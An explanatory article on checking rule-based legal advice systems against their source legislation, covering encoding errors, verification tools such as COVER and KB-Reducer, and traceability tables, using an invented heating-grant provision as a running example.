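# Checking Expert Systems Built from Regulations Against Their Source Law, and the Errors That Go Unnoticed

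## How a rule-based legal advice system works and where errors enter

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules to the facts of a case. Researchers at Stanford University began work on the first ones around 1965. Early systems identified organic molecules and diagnosed infections, and in the 1980s large companies began using the technique for tasks such as configuring computers and planning taxes. The term has since gone out of fashion, but the technique is still widely used. It suits law because much legislation is already written as rules in which a certain consequence follows if certain conditions hold. Governments, charities and firms use such programs to tell claimants whether they qualify for a benefit, or to tell caseworkers what to decide.

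Most early expert systems held a specialist's know-how, which someone had to draw out in long interviews. The rules of a system built from legislation are instead meant to represent a written source, such as a statute, regulation or official guidance. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, thought this removed nearly all of the interviewing problem, since the law's provisions are already on paper. However, the rules can depart from the statute while the program still runs normally, and these departures are often hard to see, even though anyone can compare the rules with the statute.

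A rule-based legal advice system stores its rules in a rule base, also called a knowledge base. An inference engine applies them to the facts, and a user interface collects those facts and displays the answer. Many systems also have an explanation facility, which lists the rules and facts behind a conclusion. Developers often buy everything except the rules as a ready-made package, known as a shell. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, observed that these developers assume the shell's maker has already checked the inference engine, so they mainly check the rule base. They added that inference engines rarely have precise specifications.

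The result depends on three people. The domain expert knows the subject, and in legal work is usually a lawyer, legislative drafter, policy official or caseworker. The knowledge engineer turns the expert's knowledge or the source text into rules, a step known as encoding. The user supplies the facts and reads the answer, and may be a member of the public with no legal training.

### One case from statute to answer

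An invented provision, short enough to check by eye, shows the steps:

> (1) A person qualifies for a heating grant if (a) they are 65 or over, or receive a disability allowance, and (b) their household's income does not exceed £20,000 a year.
>
> (2) A person who has lived in a care home for more than 28 days does not qualify, unless they keep a home to which they intend to return.

Before anyone writes a rule, somebody has to decide whether "income" means income before or after tax, whether a weekend at home restarts the 28-day count, and whether an adult son who lives in the spare room is part of the household. The provision leaves all of this open. Suppose the lawyer on the project settles on income before tax over the past twelve months, an unbroken stay, and everyone who shares the home. Another lawyer could reasonably choose differently, and once the choices are in the program, nobody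 reading the rules can tell which parts came from the legislature and which from the project team. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warned against this in a July 2026 consultation. It wants interpretive and discretionary elements to stay visible, "rather than being silently converted into deterministic rules", and holds that the legal text remains the binding source.

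The knowledge engineer then writes the rules. Here `x` stands for any person:

```
R1  x belongs to the eligible group
      if x is aged 65 or over

R2  x belongs to the eligible group
      if x receives a disability allowance

R3  clause 2 excludes x
      if x has lived in a care home for more than 28 days
      and not [x keeps a home to which x intends to return]

R4  x qualifies for the grant
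      if x belongs to the eligible group
      and the income of x's household is at most £20,000 a year
      and not [clause 2 excludes x]
```

The expression `not [...]` is true when the program cannot prove the statement inside the brackets. If R4 fails, the system gives its default conclusion for cases where no rule applies, which here is "does not qualify".

Suppose Ruth is 81 and lives alone on £14,000 a year. She broke her hip and has spent 42 days in a care home, but she still rents her flat and means to go back to it. The inference engine, of a kind common in legal systems, works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Ruth qualifies, it needs the three conditions of R4. For the eligible group, it tries R1 and displays a question about her age. Her answer satisfies R1, so the program skips R2 and its question about disability. Next it collects her income, which is under the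 limit. Then it tries to show that clause 2 excludes her. Her 42 days satisfy the opening condition of R3, so the program displays one more question, whether she keeps a home to which she intends to return. She answers yes, so R3 fails, the exclusion does not apply, and R4 succeeds. The screen reads "You qualify for the heating grant", and the explanation facility can list R4, R1 and her four answers.

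Unlike the question about her age, whether someone "intends to return" is a matter of judgement, and lawyers call such a phrase an open-textured term. Sergot and colleagues let the program assume that a vague condition holds and attach it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a tool for landlords and tenants in Quebec that leaves the judgement to the user but supplies material for it. A landlord can end a lease if the tenant is "frequently late" with the rent and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result. The legislation gives no number, so the tool displays summaries of past decisions, including one in which seven late payments in twelve months were enough and one in which two in three months were not. Both approaches leave part of the legal reasoning to a person.

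### The British Nationality Act program

Sergot and colleagues built their program at Imperial College London to test whether Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, could express real legislation. They chose the British Nationality Act 1981 because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, courts had not yet interpreted it. One of them, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages that July and August without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules. The small computers of the day could not hold them all, so the version running by December 1983 had about 150 rules, covering how people acquire British citizenship.

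It worked much as the heating-grant system does. A user could enter a query such as whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program then displayed questions about Peter and his father William. The user could type "why" to see the rule that had prompted a question, or "how" to see the steps that led to the answer. The team tried it on a limited number of real and hypothetical people and never meant it to be a working service.

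The article describes rules that looked right but were wrong. The act's opening provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if the father or mother is a citizen or settled there. The team's early rule for it used a simple notion of "parent". Much later in the act, section 50 counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry afterwards. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, which the opening provision does not indicate, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

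A provision on abandoned babies caused more trouble. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The natural encoding uses two negations, making the baby a citizen if `not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]`. As in R3 and R4 above, Prolog's "not" means "cannot be shown". This relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever the program cannot establish is false. Sergot and colleagues showed what happens if both negations take this meaning and nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby was not born to one. The condition then fails, and the baby is not a citizen. This is the opposite of what the act provides for the children this provision is meant to protect. They fixed the problem by treating "not born to a qualifying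 parent" as established only after both the father and the mother have been identified and neither qualifies.

Sergot and colleagues hoped that keeping the rules close to the act's wording and structure would increase confidence in their accuracy, but they acknowledged that this could not guarantee it. They argued that a programmer can derive a program rigorously from its specification, but an encoding of legislation is more like the specification itself, and there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". They saw no alternative to trial and error. A later review, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, part of a research project on computational law, adds that the encoding treats the act in isolation from other laws and court decisions, and that a user may read a vague term differently than a court would.

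### Verification, validation and the silent error

Engineers separate two kinds of checking. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, defines verification as checking that a system meets its specified requirements and validation as checking that it meets the users' actual requirements, and he repeats a well-known slogan from software engineering: verification is building the system right, validation is building the right system. Verification is largely objective, in his account, because there are absolute measures of whether a piece of software is correct. Validation is partly subjective, because somebody has to compare formal rules with informal statements. (Usage varies. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, an earlier survey, made validation the wider term and counted verification as the part of it that gives yes-or-no results.)

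For a system built from regulations, verification checks, for example, whether two rules contradict each other and whether every permitted set of facts leads to some conclusion. Validation checks whether the answers agree with the law. A rule base can pass verification and fail validation. If the lawyer's notes for the heating grant already contain the mistaken words "income less than £20,000", a rule with "less than" matches its specification exactly, but the system is still wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that an expert system is both software and a model of somebody's knowledge, so the model may be wrong even when the software is fully verified.

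A silent error is a wrong answer that the system gives without any visible sign of a fault. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) uses a similar term, "silent semantic errors", for code that runs and looks plausible but encodes the wrong legal norm, and contrasts these errors with false alarms, in which a test reports a fault although the rules are right. A false alarm takes someone an hour to deal with, but a silent error keeps imposing obligations on the wrong people, or refusing the wrong people, until someone checks.

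Several features of legal advice systems help such errors go unnoticed. Because the default answer is a refusal, claimants who needed a rule the knowledge engineer forgot are refused in the same words as those correctly refused. Users consult the system because they do not know the law, so they are poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought a poorly validated system with a beautiful interface could be dangerous because its surface quality "may induce unwarranted credibility". Many faults also affect few people, and the correct answers everyone else receives can give false reassurance. The harm can still be large, as benefit claimants in Australia and the United States have found.

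### Between the lawyer and the programmer

Some errors arise before work on the system starts. In the OECD paper *Cracking the Code*, Mohun and Roberts (2020) describe how a government rule usually gets into software. Policy makers form an intention, drafters turn it into legal text, service teams receive the text to implement, and each organisation that needs the rule in software then makes its own translation. The meaning can change at each handover, and because the translations are separate, two agencies can encode the same provision differently. Mohun and Roberts list several unresolved questions, including how to identify and correct errors in coded rules.

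*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the handover from lawyer to programmer. Fifteen small teams each built an online advice tool from an extract of the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, debts for family support, and certain educational debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". A debtor can have several of these at once, and lawyers do not dispute that a correct tool therefore has to consider each debt separately.

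Two of the fifteen tools encoded the provision correctly, one built by computer scientists and one by a mixed team. Several teams of computer scientists read the list as a chain of linked conditions and concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school. One participant remarked that this "doesn't seem right", but the pair went on. Others took any history of child support as a bar to bankruptcy, so their tools stopped there and never reached the questions about student loans. On the mixed teams, the law students mostly understood the provision, and the mistakes arose while turning it into a program. Most of the law students wrote an outline of questions and answers for their partner. One outline did not indicate whether a "yes" to the third question ended the interview or led to the next question. On another team, the programmer removed some of the messages in the lawyer's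 flowchart and added others. Programmers followed these documents even when the lawyer was telling them something different.

The teams made other errors with the phrase "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer-science teams copied it into a question for the user, and two borrowed a definition from an unrelated area of law. Five of the six mixed teams used a stricter version of the tests that courts apply.

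None of the participants recognised the errors in their own tools. The study was small, the builders were mostly students, and they had at most five hours, so its result of thirteen wrong tools out of fifteen can't be used to estimate the error rate at a tax-software company with decades of practice. Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to those of legal hackathons and small non-profit projects. Time pressure does not explain the result, though, because every team finished early.

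Language models that write legal rules make similar kinds of mistakes. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, compares Prolog written by models with correct Prolog and sorts the differences into wrong rules, wrong facts, numerical or threshold errors, and programming bugs. In legally complex areas such as housing, wrong rules are the most common error, and a valid Prolog program can still apply the wrong provision.

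### Six faulty versions of the heating grant

Each version below differs from the correct system in one place, but they all run and display a clear answer.

The *boundary error* is in the income condition of R4:

```
and the income of x's household is less than £20,000 a year
```

If a regulation requires an income that "does not exceed" £20,000 but the system tests for "less than" £20,000, the system wrongly excludes people whose income is exactly £20,000. For example, Ada is 70 and her household's income is exactly £20,000. She qualifies, but the system refuses her. At any other income, the faulty condition gives the same result as the correct one.

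In the *dropped exception*, R3 has lost its "unless" clause:

```
clause 2 excludes x
  if x has lived in a care home for more than 28 days
```

Ruth, whose case came out right above, is now refused. The stated reason would be that she has lived in a care home for more than 28 days, which is true. Exceptions have caused problems since the earliest encodings, and each further layer reverses the answer: Ruth qualifies under clause 1, is excluded by clause 2, and qualifies again because of the "unless". *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how language models handle chains of exceptions, places the problem in a forty-year line of research that includes work by Sergot and colleagues. It credits later researchers with showing that simple combinations of "and", "or" and "not" cannot faithfully represent the exception structure of legislation.

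The *misread grouping* applies the income limit only to people who claim through disability. Two rules take the place of R4:

```
x qualifies for the grant
  if x is aged 65 or over
  and not [clause 2 excludes x]

x qualifies for the grant
  if x receives a disability allowance
  and the income of x's household is at most £20,000 a year
  and not [clause 2 excludes x]
```

Carl is 68, receives no disability allowance and has a household income of £45,000 a year. He is not eligible for the grant under the law, but the system awards it to him. A programmer can easily introduce this fault by copying the words of clause 1 in order ("65 or over, or receive a disability allowance, and" so on) and forgetting the brackets, because most programming languages group "and" more tightly than "or". In the statute, only the letters (a) and (b) and a comma rule out the same reading.

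For the *clash*, the knowledge engineer has encoded the two clauses as separate rules with opposite conclusions:

```
x qualifies for the grant
  if x belongs to the eligible group
  and the income of x's household is at most £20,000 a year

x does not qualify for the grant
  if x has lived in a care home for more than 28 days
  and not [x keeps a home to which x intends to return]
```

This is the most literal version, line by line. Dora is 77, has £12,000 a year, and moved into a care home a year ago after giving up her house. Both rules fire. A human reader understands that clause 2 overrides clause 1, but the rule base doesn't record that priority, so the outcome depends on how the program runs. If it tries the rules in order and stops at the first conclusion, it reports that Dora qualifies, although the law excludes her. Even calling this a contradiction takes a human decision. Under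 Preece's definition in the earlier survey, two conclusions clash if domain experts have declared that they cannot both hold in the real world.

The *outdated amount* needs no mistake at the time of writing. The legislature later raises the income limit to £22,000, and R4 keeps its old line:

```
and the income of x's household is at most £20,000 a year
```

Emil is 66 and his household has an income of £21,000 a year. The system correctly refuses him the day before the change, but the day after, it incorrectly refuses him in the same words.

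With a *misworded question*, R1 to R4 are all correct. R4 uses household income, but the question on the screen is "What is your income?" Fatima is 72 and has a pension of £9,000, and her husband earns £18,000, so their household income is £27,000, well over either limit. She truthfully enters 9,000, and the program stores it as household income and awards the grant. If she opens the explanation, she finds the correct rule and, beneath it, a household income of £9,000.

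## Automatic checks for contradictions and gaps

Some of the faults in these six versions can be found by reading the rules, before anyone enters a case. Engineers call this search static verification, because the system does not run during the check. A separate program reads the rule base and lists anomalies, such as contradictions and gaps. A person then has to decide whether each anomaly is a real fault, which for a system built from legislation means going back to the source text.

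### The rule checker for ONCOCIN

The method comes from medicine. ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in drug trials, where a written protocol fixes the dose for each visit. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a book chapter by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe based on their 1982 article, describes a checker they built while ONCOCIN's rule base was still growing. According to Preece, most people regard the checker as the first verification tool for expert systems.

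The checker first groups the rules that set the same variable in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it collects every condition the rules mention, builds a table with one row for each combination of values, and marks which rules apply in each row. Rules that apply in the same row conflict if their results differ, and one of them may be redundant if their results are the same. A row with no rule points to a missing rule, and the program displays a draft of it with the conclusion blank for the expert to fill in.

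In one worked example, the rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan according to whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. A table of the possible combinations has eight rows. The checker found one redundant pair of rules, one conflicting pair, and two rows of the table without a rule. Both gaps were in the half of the table where the blood counts call for a lower dose. The other half had no gaps because a default rule, which applies only when the ordinary rules fail, covered all four rows.

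The chapter's other table shows the same effect more clearly, although Suwa and colleagues do not remark on it. It sets the dose of another drug by the patient's white blood cell count. One rule gives 25 per cent for counts from 1.5 up to 2.0 thousand, another gives 50 per cent for somewhat higher counts, and the default is 100 per cent. Neither rule covers counts below 1.5 thousand, where the patient is most vulnerable, yet the checker reported "No problems were found." Another part of ONCOCIN may well postpone treatment at such counts, but the table does not show whether it does.

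The team did not publish counts of what the checker found, but they report that it suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once the program proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense, and while discussing it the team realised that several yes/no items were really alternative values of a single item. Both doctors and engineers found the tables easier to read than the individual rules.

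Suwa and colleagues also recognised that a purely logical check reports too many possible errors, because a table of every combination of conditions includes pregnant men and alcoholic infants. They considered only conflicts certain to be errors and thought an expert had to judge the rest.

### Four kinds of anomaly

ONCOCIN's checker compared rules within one table. Later tools also followed chains, in which the conclusion of one rule is a condition of the next. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes an early one, CHECK, built for the aerospace company Lockheed. CHECK looked for circular chains and unnecessary conditions as well as redundant and conflicting rules. By 1992, when Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh published their survey *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, researchers could sort the anomalies into four families.

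Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* gives logical definitions in which R is the rule base. An environment E is a set of input facts that could occur together in reality, and C(R, E) is the set of conclusions that the rules yield from those facts.

A rule r is *redundant* if removing it never changes the conclusions:

```
C(R, E) = C(R without r, E)      for every environment E
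```

Redundant rules do no harm at first. Suppose the heating-grant rule base contains two copies of R1 and the legislature raises the qualifying age to 67. If the knowledge engineer updates only one copy, the other still accepts people aged 65 and 66. Two rules may also be identical because one has lost a condition that used to distinguish it.

A rule base is *contradictory* (Preece's word is "ambivalent") if some environment leads to conclusions that cannot hold together:

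```
C(R, E) contains every member of a forbidden set      for some environment E
```

A program can recognise "qualifies" and "does not qualify" as a forbidden pair from their form alone. It can detect most other forbidden pairs, such as "male" and "pregnant", only after somebody has declared them incompatible.

*Circularity* means that a conclusion depends on itself, so the rules can establish it only if it is already among the facts. An engineer could introduce circularity into R3 by splitting its last condition into "keeps a home" and "intends to return", then defining the first as having somewhere one intends to return to and the second as keeping a home.

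The fourth family is *deficiency*, or missing rules:

```
C(R, E) contains no final answer      for some environment E
```

Preece's survey defines deficiency more broadly, as a case where the rules fail to produce a conclusion they should. No program can test for this from the rules alone, because the correct conclusions depend on the law.

### How the programs search

EVA, a Lockheed tool from 1986–93, tests whether a rule is redundant by removing it from the rule base, assuming only that a hypothetical individual meets its conditions, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. For example, the rule that every professor is a graduate is redundant if the remaining rules include one that every professor has a doctorate and another that everyone with a doctorate is a graduate.

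KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Labs in 1987, looks for contradictions by working forwards from the facts. It first arranges the rules in levels. Rules that use only input facts are at level 0, and every other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on. Rules that form a circle cannot be given a level, so circularity comes to light at this stage. The program then works upwards, and for each conclusion it records the smallest sets of facts that are enough to establish it. For the heating grant with the clash, it would record these:

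```
qualifies           {65 or over, income within limit}
                    {disability allowance, income within limit}

does not qualify    {over 28 days in care home, no home to return to}
```

The program compares every set for one conclusion with every set for the opposite one. No set here includes another, and no declaration prevents them from occurring together, so KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction. It arises when a person of 65 or over, with an income within the limit, has spent more than 28 days in a care home and has no home to return to. This is Dora's case, which the program finds without anyone having to think of it first. ONCOCIN's table would also show the contradiction, because both rules would apply in the same rows. A cruder check that compares rules in pairs, and reports them only if the conditions of one include the conditions of the other, would miss it.

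Preece's COVER runs the fastest checks first. Its integrity check lists the values that each data item can take, either from a user's answer or from a rule, and uses the list to find conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule mentions. The time this takes is proportional to the number of rules. COVER then compares rules in pairs, and a rule base of 500 rules, the size of the full British Nationality Act translation, has about 125,000 pairs. Finally, it traces every chain of rules. Preece and Shinghal put the number of chains at about b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average length of a chain. With three conditions per rule, this gives 81 chains at an average length of four rules and 59,049 at an average length of ten.

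### Thirty-two rows and a billion rows

Rules R1 to R4 use five yes/no conditions: whether the person is 65 or over, receives a disability allowance, has a household income within the limit, has spent more than 28 days in a care home, and keeps a home to return to. These conditions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Three of the four combinations of age and allowance put a person in the eligible group, one of the two income answers meets the limit, and three of the four care-home combinations avoid the exclusion. So 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 combinations qualify and 23 do not.

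A lawyer could read all 32 rows in a few minutes, but each further condition doubles the number. With 30 conditions there are 1,073,741,824 rows, which would take 34 years to read at one row a second. KB-Reducer's theoretical worst case is larger, because each fact can be present, absent or unmentioned. This gives 3^n combinations for n facts, or about 847 billion for 25 facts. Ginsberg argued that people rarely write rule bases that draw so many distinctions. In one run on 570 rules, the program needed about 35,000 sets of facts and ten hours of processor time.

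Partitioning the rules, as ONCOCIN's checker does, reduces the number of rows to check. The heating grant splits into tables of four rows for the eligible group, four for the exclusion, and eight for the final decision, for a total of 16 rows instead of 32. If 30 conditions fall into ten independent groups of three, ten tables of eight rows and one of 1,024 replace a single table of about a billion. This works only where the legislation has that structure, and the tables grow again if a provision mixes conditions from several groups.

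A decision table shortens the list by merging rows in which some answers make no difference. With the eligible group as a single column, the whole grant fits into five rows:

| Income within limit | In eligible group | Over 28 days in care home | Keeps a home | Result | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | refuse | 16 |
| Yes | No | – | – | refuse | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | qualify | 6 |
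| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | qualify | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | refuse | 3 |

The dashes also remove questions that make little sense, such as whether someone who has never been in a care home intends to return from one. The last column adds up to 32, so no combination is missing.

To limit its search for missing rules, COVER tries small combinations of data items first, so once it has found a gap it does not list the larger combinations that include it. It also combines only items that already appear together in a rule or a chain of rules, so it may not report a missing rule that needs two items the engineer never related to each other. Preece considers this a limitation of every such program, since they all work from the rules that exist. If the engineer had forgotten clause 2 altogether, no anomaly would show that it was missing. Finding the omission would require comparing the rules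 with the source text, provision by provision.

A constraint solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, without listing every combination. To look for a gap, the engineer specifies the permitted facts and the condition that no rule reaches a conclusion. The solver either returns a set of facts that meets the condition or proves that none exists. It can rule out whole blocks of combinations in one step, and because it treats income as a number, it can find a gap that occurs at only one amount. Hard problems can still take exponential time.

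### What the tools found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems that the developers considered finished and had already delivered after testing, typically with many cases. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* summarises the anomalies in four of them. Size is the number of rules or equivalent items.

| System | Size | Redundancy | Contradiction | Circularity | Missing rules |
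|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR (NASA, fault diagnosis) | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES (choosing adhesive tape) | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN (UK health service, care planning) | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 (Bell Canada, fault diagnosis) | 1060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

COVER found real and potentially serious faults in all four. One rule in the NASA system was meant to report a failure in the equipment that holds an astronaut's manoeuvring unit steady. The rule required this equipment to be off while the gyroscope was on, which could not happen, so it could never fire. It should have required the equipment to be on. Without COVER, the only symptom would have been a diagnosis that never appeared. In DISPLAN, one rule recorded that a homeless patient was not going home, while another marked the same item as irrelevant. DISPLAN also contained a redundant rule left over from an incomplete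 revision.

Some reports did not point to faults. The Bell Canada system contained pairs of rules in which the more general one looked redundant, but the developers relied on the software to try the more specific rule first. COVER also reported a missing rule there for someone who found that no fuse had blown and then replaced the fuse. (The summary table has a dash for missing rules in this system, although the original study prints this one.) Preece and Shinghal found three kinds of report least useful: redundant pairs that the rule order resolves, loops that the designers intended, and gaps where the system was supposed to do nothing. The integrity checks took little effort and gave the most benefit for that effort.

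None of these systems encoded legislation. DISPLAN probably comes closest, since its rules are general statements about any patient or service, as legal rules are about any person. It also had by far the most contradictions, and Preece and Shinghal suspected that designers have more opportunities to make mistakes when they write rules in this general form.

Other researchers have planted faults to measure how many a tool finds. Preece reviewed three such experiments. At the University of Minnesota, a tool that only compared pairs of rules found 38 per cent of the faults planted in the specification of a 41-rule system, 27 per cent of those in its design and 19 per cent of those in its implementation. In two nuclear-power systems, the contractor SAIC found that people using a tool detected almost twice as many faults as people without one, in 18 per cent less time, and made half as many false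 reports. Those who used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59 per cent of the faults. At the University of Savoie, a checker for redundancy and contradiction found at least 35 per cent of the planted faults in each version of a 207-rule system, and a checker for missing rules found at least 27 per cent. The results depend on which faults the researchers thought of planting, and Preece warned against combining them because the systems and tools differed so much.

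A check in finance was less productive. Spreeuwenberg's *Using Verification and Validation Techniques for High Quality Business Rules* describes running VALENS, a Dutch checker, on an insurance rule base at the Postbank just as the bank began its own tests. VALENS found many redundant and obsolete items but no real errors, and the bank's tests revealed no errors that VALENS could have found. Spreeuwenberg co-founded the company that made VALENS, so this modest result is easier to believe than a glowing one would have been.

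### How a default refusal hides a gap

What automatic checks can detect depends heavily on how the engineer writes the rules, as the boundary error ("less than £20,000" instead of "at most £20,000") shows. Because refusal is the default, every environment has an answer, so C(R, E) is never empty and a check for missing rules finds nothing. A contradiction can't arise either, because no rule concludes that a person does not qualify.

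Now suppose the engineer also writes out the grounds for refusal:

```
N1  x does not qualify
      if the income of x's household exceeds £20,000 a year

N2  x does not qualify
      if x is under 65
      and x does not receive a disability allowance

N3  x does not qualify
      if x has lived in a care home for more than 28 days
      and x does not keep a home to which x intends to return
```

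Ada is 70 and has a household income of exactly £20,000. The faulty R4 does not apply to her because her income is not less than the limit, and N1 does not apply because her income does not exceed it. N2 and N3 do not apply either, so no rule fires. A checker that handles numbers reports a gap at £20,000. If the system goes live anyway, it can show Ada a message that it has no answer and that she should contact an adviser.

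The refusal rules are a second encoding of the same provision, so they can expose other errors. Under the misread grouping, Carl, who is 68 with £45,000 a year, satisfies both the faulty award rule and N1, so the checker reports a contradiction. If R3 has lost its "unless" clause but N3 has kept it, Ruth satisfies neither R4 nor any ground for refusal, so the checker reports a gap.

This protection disappears if the two encodings share an origin. An engineer who thinks the limit means "less than £20,000" will probably write "£20,000 or more" in N1, leaving no gap or overlap between the rules. The same happens if software generates the refusals by negating R4. KB-Reducer treats a default this way, negating the sets of facts that establish a conclusion to obtain the cases where it fails. If N3 refers to R3 instead of restating the exception, both rules contain the same omission. Writing refusals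 separately also means more rules to maintain, which may be why many systems rely on a default.

Spreeuwenberg gives the example of a rental firm's policy that each car needs a service every three months or 5,000 miles. A literal translation tests whether the months equal 3 or the miles equal 5,000. A car at four months and 5,200 miles satisfies neither test, so if "no service needed" is the default, the system misses overdue cars like this one. Her corrected version uses "at least" and adds a rule for when a car does not need a service.

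Antoniou, in *Verification and correctness issues for nonmonotonic knowledge bases*, observed that little research on anomalies had dealt with rule bases that include defaults. COVER's users could often dismiss a report that no rule applied because doing nothing was the right outcome, but in a benefits system, doing nothing means turning someone away.

### Consistent, complete and wrong

Even if a rule base has written refusals and the automatic checks find no problems, it can misstate the law. Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, compare a consistency check to checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the computer to store. That check is useful, but a program that passes it may still calculate the wrong thing.

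Two errors in the heating grant rules produce wrong answers without creating a gap or contradiction. With the "unless" clause missing from R3 and refusal as the default, the system still answers all 32 combinations, but 3 of the answers are wrong. The misread grouping gives 6 wrong answers, all of them awards to people over the income limit.

Checking the rules against each other cannot reveal the outdated amount or the misworded question, even with separate refusal rules, because neither the new statute nor the wording on the screen is part of the rule base. After the legislature raises the limit, R4 and N1 both still use £20,000, so the check finds no contradiction.

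Meseguer and Preece suggest adding properties taken from the subject itself, for example that a medical system must never prescribe a life-threatening dose. An equivalent for the grant would be that nobody whose household income exceeds the current legal limit may receive it. A checker can test this property for every environment, but someone must first read the provision correctly and state the property, and it must be updated when the limit changes.

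### Checks at the Dutch tax administration

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration builds calculation services with ALEF (Agile Law Execution Factory). ALEF's rules are written in RegelSpraak, a language that COHUBICOL describes as readable by non-technical experts and executable by a machine. *Are tax specialists the new programmers* (2020) lists income tax calculations and wage tax tables among the services already in use.

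*Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes three types of check, drawn from the administration's instructions to the people who build these models. Path checks test whether the system uses each element, which helps to find redundant ones. Assignment checks test whether every element receives a value. Logical checks look for contradictions among a rule's conditions. The instructions present the path and assignment checks as questions for the modeller, including whether the service uses every input, whether it can produce every output from the inputs, and whether every variable has a value.

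Zuurmond and colleagues applied this to the calculation of interest on tax assessments. When a modeller selects the question of whether the system can produce all its output, the tool lists any variable it cannot derive, such as the start or end date of the interest period. It also shows a diagram of the connections, so the modeller can see where the derivation fails.

A path check could catch the dropped exception in the heating grant. ALEF keeps its description of people and their attributes separate from its rules. If the modeller has listed "keeps a home to which they intend to return" as an attribute but R3 lacks its "unless" clause, the check reports that no rule uses the attribute, which gives the modeller a reason to look at clause 2 again. If the modeller also overlooked the exception when listing the attributes, the check reports nothing.

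These checks are more like COVER's integrity check, which takes little computation, than its search through chains of rules. None of the listed questions covers whether every permitted combination of facts leads to the right kind of answer, so a service could pass all the checks and still contain Ada's boundary error.

### When the anomaly is in the legislation

A checker can also correctly report an anomaly in rules that copy the law faithfully, because the law contains the same anomaly. *Model-Based Validation and Verification of Anomalies in Legislation* distinguishes anomalies in the model of a law from anomalies in the law itself. The checker's output alone does not show which kind an anomaly is.

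If a statute creates one grant for people "under 65" and another for people "over 65", and an official reads "over 65" as 66 or older, someone aged exactly 65 gets neither. A careful encoding reproduces that gap, and the checker reports it. An engineer who treats the report as a programming mistake and changes "over 65" to "65 or over" removes the anomaly but also decides who receives public money. The checker no longer reports a gap, and the system may give an answer with no basis in the statute. The engineer should instead refer the question to the lawyers or policy officials and record their decision.

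The Dutch tax administration wanted to find such defects before a law took effect. In 1999 it started POWER, a research programme managed by Tom van Engers, to translate legal sources into formal models from which it could also build expert systems. The European Commission supported the work from 2001 under the name E-POWER. CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, describes E-POWER's tools as breaking down legal sources and checking them for inconsistencies and "legal anomalies". The full method took too much effort for everyday drafting, so the team made a lighter version for legislative and policy work, but the administration was slow to adopt it. The 2020 timeline of the administration's work on executable legislation begins with E-POWER and leads to ALEF.

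An insurer wanted to check the conditions of its policies, so a project team turned the text into formal models and then into rules. The VALENS checker found a large amount of redundancy in the rules. Spreeuwenberg explains that this indicated terms the policy text defined more than once, and in different ways. The insurer changed the text, which it could do because it had written the policy. An agency that finds two definitions of "income" in a statute cannot change the statute, so it has to choose one definition for its system until the legislature or a court settles the matter.

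## Matching every rule to a provision and every provision to a rule

The automatic checks described so far do not use the statute. To find a provision that the knowledge engineer forgot, or a rule with no basis in law, someone has to compare the rule base with its source text. A traceability table records the comparison by linking each provision to the rules that encode it.

A reviewer can use the table in two directions. In forward tracing, the reviewer looks for the rule that encodes each provision of the source text. If a provision has no rule, the rule base has an omission. In backward tracing, the reviewer looks for the provision behind each rule. If a rule has no provision, somebody may have invented it, kept it after the legislature repealed its source, or based it on a decision they didn't record.

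### The heating grant traced both ways

The forward table for the correct rule base has five rows, one for each condition in the text:

| Provision | Condition in the text | Where the rules encode it |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a), first half | 65 or over | R1 |
| 1(a), second half | receives a disability allowance | R2 |
| 1(b) | household income does not exceed £20,000 a year | R4, income condition |
| 2, main part | more than 28 days in a care home | R3, first condition |
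| 2, "unless" | keeps a home to which they intend to return | R3, second condition |

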